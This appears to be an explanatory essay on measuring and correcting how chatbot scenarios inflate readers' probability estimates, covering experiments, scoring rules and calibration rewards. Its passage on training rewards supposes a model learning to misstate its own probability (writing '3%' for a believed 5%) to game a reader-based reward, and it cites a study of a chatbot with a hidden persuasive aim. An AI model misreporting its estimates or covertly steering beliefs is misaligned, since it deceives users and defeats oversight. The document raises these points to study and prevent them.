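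> In February your company signs a contract for new claims software. The trial in the Leeds office beats every target, and by autumn the board wants savings. One Monday your manager cancels your weekly meeting. Two teams merge. Then, on a grey morning in March, you open an email headed "Your role" and read that Friday will be your last day. Of course, this is only one possible future.

Here is one possible revision, with invented figures. A real answer would need to say where its base rate came from.

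> I think there is about a 5% chance that you will lose your job by the end of next March, though better information could move that to anywhere between 2% and 10%. I started from the redundancy rate at similar insurers, and I know nothing about your team. Here is one way you could lose your job. Your company buys claims software (40% likely). It then cuts claims jobs (25% if it buys the software). The cuts include your team (40% if there are cuts). You are one of the people who leave (50% if your team is included). The chance of all four is 2%, and the other 3% covers different routes, such as a takeover or an office move. You could also keep your job after your company buys the software and the trial goes well. In that case, several of your colleagues might retire in the spring without being replaced, while the rest of you handle the difficult claims that the software can't settle. Overall,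 you have about a 5% chance of losing your job and a 95% chance of keeping it. If you find out that the company has signed a software contract, the 5% rises to about 8%.

Once the company has signed, the first step is certain, so the story's probability rises from 2% to 5%. The other routes still add 3%, which brings the total to 8%.

| Change | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate comes first and again at the end | A story can push a base rate aside | Krosnick and colleagues support repeating it at the end; untested for scenarios |
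| "About 5%" replaces "possible" | People disagree about what "possible" means | Petridis and colleagues; Budescu's studies also support adding numbers |
| A range follows the estimate | It shows how much the model doesn't know | Van der Bles and colleagues found little loss of trust; untested for scenarios |
| Each step has a probability, and so does the whole story | Readers may mistake the chance of one step for the chance of the story | Untested |
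| A second story has a different ending | A believable alternative reduces the effect of explaining an outcome | Hirt and Markman, whose participants wrote their own explanations |
| The email, the grey morning and the cancelled meeting are gone | Events that are easy to picture can seem more likely | Sherman and colleagues, on imagining an illness; untested for this kind of edit |
| The general disclaimer is gone | It gives no probability, and warnings often fail | Marsh and Fazio, on false facts in fiction |
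| The answer names a fact that would change the estimate | The reader can check it and update | Untested |

The revised answer is more than twice as long as the original, so it takes longer to read. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence, so the extra detail could lead the claims handler to trust the 5% too much. If she wants only the estimate, the first paragraph is enough.

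## How could the distortion and its correction be measured?

One experiment could test both whether a chatbot's scenario inflates readers' probability estimates and whether the rewritten answer reduces that effect. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented to show how the measures would work.

### Five groups of readers

Researchers would choose events whose outcomes will be known within a few months, such as a named insurer announcing at least 500 redundancies by 30 June. They would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups and ask for the event's probability as a number out of 1,000, so people could easily give answers below 1%.

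| What the group reads | Average estimate (invented) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 5% |
| The question and a plain list of facts | 7% |
| A scenario that contains the same facts | 12% |
| The scenario with a probability | 8% |
| The scenario with a rival scenario | 9% |

With only the question-alone and scenario groups, researchers would see a rise from 5% to 12% but couldn't tell how much of it was reasonable. The scenario might mention that the insurer has signed a contract for claims software, which is real evidence. People who read the plain list also learn about the contract, but without the characters, the grey morning or the chain of events. The rise from 5% to 7% is therefore the effect of the information, and the remaining rise to 12% is the effect of turning it into a story.

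This also sets the target for a correction, which should bring readers' estimates back to 7%. A correction that brought them back to 5% would have made readers ignore the contract.

The facts in a scenario may affect users' sense of probability more than the story does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policies with an AI or a human persuader. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. Opinions about policies aren't probabilities, but researchers testing scenarios could easily mistake the effect of many claims for the effect of vividness unless they also tested a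 plain list of the same claims.

To write a fair list, researchers would have to remove the scenario's invented events and keep every true fact, along with any general mechanism the story relies on, such as "insurers that buy this software sometimes cut claims staff". The list should be about as long as the scenario, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise confidence. The rival scenario should use the same facts and differ only in its invented events, since new information could otherwise explain its effect.

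Even a fair list of the ways an event could happen can inflate estimates, as research on unpacking shows, so 7% may already be too high. The comparison would then underestimate the total inflation, but it would still measure how much the story adds.

Two more groups would be useful if the budget allowed. One would read the scenario as a bare chain of causes, without names or sensory detail, to separate the effect of causal coherence from that of vividness. The other would see the model's probability without any story. Readers who see a probability may copy it, and comparison with this group would show whether a story still moves their estimates away from it.

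### Measuring the shift

The simplest measure is the difference between two groups in percentage points, but it treats a rise from 1% to 8% like a rise from 50% to 57%. The first makes an event eight times as likely. Log-odds handle this better:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 5% to 12% is a shift of 0.95 in log-odds, 0.36 of it from the facts and 0.59 from the story. In the invented results, adding a probability removes about three-quarters of the story's effect, and adding a rival scenario removes about half.

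By Bayes' rule, a shift in log-odds is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so readers who move from 5% to 12% have treated the text as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.6. But 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers would need to decide in advance how to treat them, for example by counting 0% as 0.05%.

### Checking whether estimates are consistent

Researchers can detect some errors in probability estimates before the outcome is known. Suppose an insurer can do exactly one of three things by June: cut claims staff, keep the same number or hire more. Each participant reads a story for each outcome and then estimates the three probabilities on separate screens. If a participant answers 30%, 65% and 30%, the estimates add up to 125%, so at least one must be too high.

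The same person has to read all three stories. If separate groups each read one, each group might learn a different fact that reasonably raised its estimate, so a total above 100% would not prove distortion. Researchers would also need the total from people who read no stories, since that can exceed 100% too.

Participants could also estimate the probability of the outcome and of the whole story, again on separate screens. Anyone who rates the story as more probable than the outcome has broken the conjunction rule. Random slips will produce some of these errors, so the useful figure is the difference in error rates between groups. This measure will miss a lot of inflation, because a reader who doubles both estimates still follows the rule.

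Another measure is the gap between the model's estimate and the reader's. If the model gives 6% in a separate conversation and the reader says 12%, the gap is 0.76 in log-odds. The gap measures how well the text conveyed the model's estimate, but both figures could be wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues studied a similar gap for exam and trivia answers and simulated a way to reduce it. They kept only the cases in which the wording, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the readers' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Researchers who test scenarios should therefore also ask participants to make a decision, such as how much to pay for insurance against the event.

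### Scoring estimates against what happened

Whether readers end up closer to the truth is a question only real outcomes can answer. For the Brier score, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the reader says q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the result, p(1 − p), comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The second part, (q − p)², is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. This makes the rule a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 5%, a reader who says 12% gets an extra expected penalty of 0.07², or 0.0049.

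The logarithmic score is also proper. It penalises a reader by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. In the same example, the expected extra penalty is about 0.029. But if one reader gives 0% to an event that happens, their penalty is infinite, and so is the group's average. The Brier score is therefore safer for people who haven't practised forecasting.

Expected calibration error measures calibration directly. Researchers sort estimates into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and calculate

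error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average estimate − share of events that happened|

If readers give each event in a large set a 12% chance and 5% of the events happen, the error is 0.07. The formula doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so researchers should report that too.

A low calibration error doesn't make estimates useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 events happen. Someone who says 10% every time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.09. A second person says 40% for 20 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 happen. This person also has a calibration error of zero, but a better Brier score, 0.0675, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found the same problem when language models rate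 texts for researchers, and recommends reporting both measures.

| Measure | Example | Does it need outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in log-odds | 5% to 12% is 0.95 | No |
| Total over exclusive outcomes | 30% + 65% + 30% = 125% | No |
| Rate of conjunction violations | 60 of 390 readers is 15% | No |
| Gap between model and reader | 6% and 12% differ by 0.76 in log-odds | No |
| Extra Brier score | 0.0049 if readers say 12% and the true chance is 5% | Yes |
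| Expected calibration error | 0.07 if readers say 12% and 5% of events happen | Yes |

### How many readers and how many events?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations between two groups (80% power), a study needs about 15.7/d² people per group. For a small effect of 0.2, that is about 392 per group, or 1,960 across five groups. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 300 per group to detect an effect of 0.23.

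An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If readers' log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would be a rise from 5% to about 6.6%. A rise from 5% to 12% would be more than three times as large in log-odds, and a study could detect it with about 40 people per group. Making several comparisons increases the risk of a false positive, however, and a strict correction for four comparisons would raise the number of people needed to detect the smaller effect from 390 to about 560 per group.

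Asking people for an estimate before they read would reduce the number of participants needed. If estimates before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7, about 200 people per group would be enough instead of 390. However, someone who has just written "5%" may stick to it out of consistency. Researchers could ask a random half of each group for the earlier estimate and check whether being asked changed the later answers.

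The Brier score needs far more events than the other measures. If every event had a 5% chance, and one group always said 5% while another always said 12%, it would take about 300 independent events to detect the 0.0049 difference in their expected scores with 80% power. Having ten thousand people read a single scenario wouldn't solve this, since there would still be only one outcome. Researchers could avoid waiting for outcomes by using obscure events that have already happened or failed to happen, as long as neither the participants nor the model knew the results.

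Using many events also keeps the results from depending on one unusually good or bad story. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that each of their experiments compared the program with just one expert-written text.

### A month later

An estimate given one minute after reading may not last. *As-If Machine* participants answered questions only right after writing, so nobody knows whether the satellite attack still felt close to them a week later.

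Research on political persuasion suggests that much of the effect would fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In their studies of opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could no longer detect.

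Shifts in probability estimates might fade faster or slower than shifts in opinion. People could forget the story's details and return to their old estimate, or they could forget that the details came from a story and start treating them as facts. Researchers could tell which happened by asking people a month later to estimate the probability and to say where particular details came from.

A later test needs a much larger sample. If an effect of 0.2 standard deviations fell to 40% of its original size, detecting it would take about 2,450 people per group. With 390 per group, researchers could easily miss the effect and wrongly conclude that it had gone. People also drop out, and if the most frightened readers were the least likely to return, those who remained would be calmer than the original group. In their opinion studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to an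 AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates, and that the AI's advantage held under different assumptions about the missing people.

### Long conversations

Most people respond to a chatbot's scenario by asking what happens next, objecting to a step or describing their own job. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model, so an experiment that only shows people finished texts could underestimate a chatbot's effect on their sense of probability.

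In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from an AI that was arguing against their view. Of the 84 people, 44 barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partly back. A single measurement at the end would have missed the early peak, which matters because a user might act halfway through the conversation, for example by selling shares.

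Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change people's answers, since people may try to be consistent. An experiment on scenarios could ask half the participants for an estimate after every message and the other half only at the end. If the two halves' final estimates were the same on average, the repeated questions probably had little effect on the answers.

*Talk2AI* (2026) followed people for longer, with each participant discussing one topic with the same model over four weeks. It criticises studies that reduce persuasion to a single end point. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed conversations in which people or chatbots endorsed delusions. In its statistical model, the chatbot's influence on the person remained detectable for nine messages, and the person's influence on the chatbot for four. Such conversations are unusual, but they show why researchers should track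 influence in both directions. A user who comes to believe a story more strongly may write messages that lead the model to write a more extreme one.

### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

The same measures could help to train models. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. Earlier definitions of calibration covered single claims, such as "I'm 70% sure that it's Leeds", but a long answer contains many claims with different degrees of confidence, so no single number can express its confidence. In their definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading its text.

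They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in this way:

1. They took trivia questions with known answers and turned each into a request for a paragraph about the topic.
2. The model wrote many paragraphs for each request. Another model combined them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. A claim in 90% of the paragraphs would get about 90% confidence.
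3. They trained the model to write paragraphs like these.
4. The model then wrote new paragraphs. A program that stood in for the reader extracted the possible answers to the trivia question from each paragraph and gave each a probability.
5. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this artificial reader had given to the right answer.

The reward was −0.51 if the paragraph led the reader to assign a probability of 60% to the right answer, and −4.6 if it led the reader to assign 1%. This scoring therefore rewarded the model for sounding confident when it was likely to be right, and penalized it heavily for confidently misleading the reader.

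When Band and colleagues tested the method on people, those who read text produced with it made much better calibrated forecasts than those who read text by a model trained only to be accurate. Their forecasts were also at least about as accurate. However, the researchers had told people to ignore their own knowledge, so the experiment measured how well the text conveyed levels of confidence, not what readers with their own opinions would believe.

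Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a phrase such as "probably" as the spread of probabilities that different readers might take from it. Their method rewrites a finished answer so that its wording matches a calibrated level of confidence. It improved calibration by up to 58% on questions similar to those they had used to develop it.

Researchers could apply Band's idea to scenarios by replacing trivia questions with real events and rewarding the model according to the probability readers gave to what happened. The weak point would be the artificial reader, which wouldn't be frightened by an email headed "Your role" as a person might be. A model could therefore earn a high reward by putting a calibrated number in a story that still inflated people's estimates. Band and colleagues argue that reading isn't fundamentally hard, which is fair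 when the task is to find "60%" in a paragraph.

### Training with calibration rewards

It is simpler to train a model to state accurate probabilities, without involving a reader. Companies often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident wrong guess then costs no more than a cautious one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q after each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

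reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0.

| Answer | Confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 |
| Right | 10% | 0.19 |
| Wrong | 10% | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 |

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong with 0% confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated and useless. The algebra rules this out. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

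p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by setting q equal to p, which gives an average score of p², and choosing the answer with the highest p. An honest 50% answer scores 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores zero.

The logarithmic score would not work here in place of the Brier score, because the model could do better by being wrong on purpose. An honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for proper scores with a limited range, provided the reward for being correct is large enough in comparison.

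On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, which the models had not trained on, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21. That is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average on unfamiliar questions shouldn't be trusted to estimate the probability of a war.

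Later work has changed the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons as well as its confidence in the final answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out probability is across possibilities.

None of these rewards would change the story around the number. Rewarding the model only for the accuracy of readers' final estimates could teach it to misreport its own estimate. If vivid stories reliably add 0.59 to readers' log-odds, a model whose own estimate is 5% would score best by writing "3%". Readers would end up near 5%, but anyone who looked only at the number would be misled. A better reward would score the model's stated probability and the reader's estimate separately, so that the model had to reduce inflation by changing the story.

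### Can models stand in for readers?

Recruiting 2,000 people for every new version of a chatbot would be slow and expensive. Researchers could use language models to simulate the readers instead, but models don't react to scenarios as people do.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write 8,356 short scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Gemini 3 Flash gave them an average of 4.81 out of 5 for plausibility, while 45 workers in the jobs concerned gave an average of 4.03. The model rated every scenario and each worker rated only ten, so part of the gap could come from which scenarios the workers saw. But each worker's ten were a random sample of those for their job, which makes a large bias less likely.

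The model rated the scenarios as less useful than the workers did, and much less original (1.80 against 2.96), so it wasn't simply more generous. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that it recognised patterns it had seen before. If familiarity also raises a model's plausibility ratings, a model would be a poor judge of the kind of story that other models write. The researchers checked a sample with GPT-4o, and the two models almost always agreed on whether a scenario was broadly plausible. This shows that the models share a standard, but it doesn't show that people use the same one.

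Predicting changes in belief is harder still. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden aim. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Four models then predicted the second rating from the first rating and the conversation. The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, much better than chance. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have worked about as well as the weaker models.

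Average errors across the whole group were much smaller, from 1.6 points too low to 2.8 too high. Models might therefore be good enough to compare large effects on groups, but not for scenarios about rare events, where the effect of interest could be a rise from 5% to 7%.

Artificial readers can also be far too easy to persuade. Moore and colleagues tested a program that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Ordinary model readers' agreement with the claim shifted more in response to this program than to real arguments by GPT-5. One reader went from 3% to 92% agreement after a few repetitions. A developer who used readers like this to choose between versions of a chatbot might pick the one that repeats itself.

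Moore's team built an artificial reader that keeps a record of related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. Its beliefs shifted less in response to repetition than to arguments. GPT-5.4 rated its behaviour about as humanlike as that of real participants, but when the researchers compared the artificial readers' answers with real people's, the new reader was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones.

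*KnowledgeGain* (2026) suggests a more careful way to use simulated readers. It measures what people learn from science news by questioning them before and after they read. It then adjusts the simulated readers until their pattern of answers matches that of the human readers, including how often they say they don't know. The simulated readers score large numbers of articles, and people make the final check.

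For scenarios, the adjustment should target the difference between people's estimates after the plain list and after the story. An artificial reader that gives 7% after both may be more rational than a person, but it can't measure how much the story inflates people's estimates. Developers could use artificial readers that reproduce this difference to discard the worst versions of an answer, then test the rest on people. They would have to repeat the comparison with people whenever they changed the model or the kind of event, because an artificial reader adjusted to stories about redundancies may react differently to one about a war.
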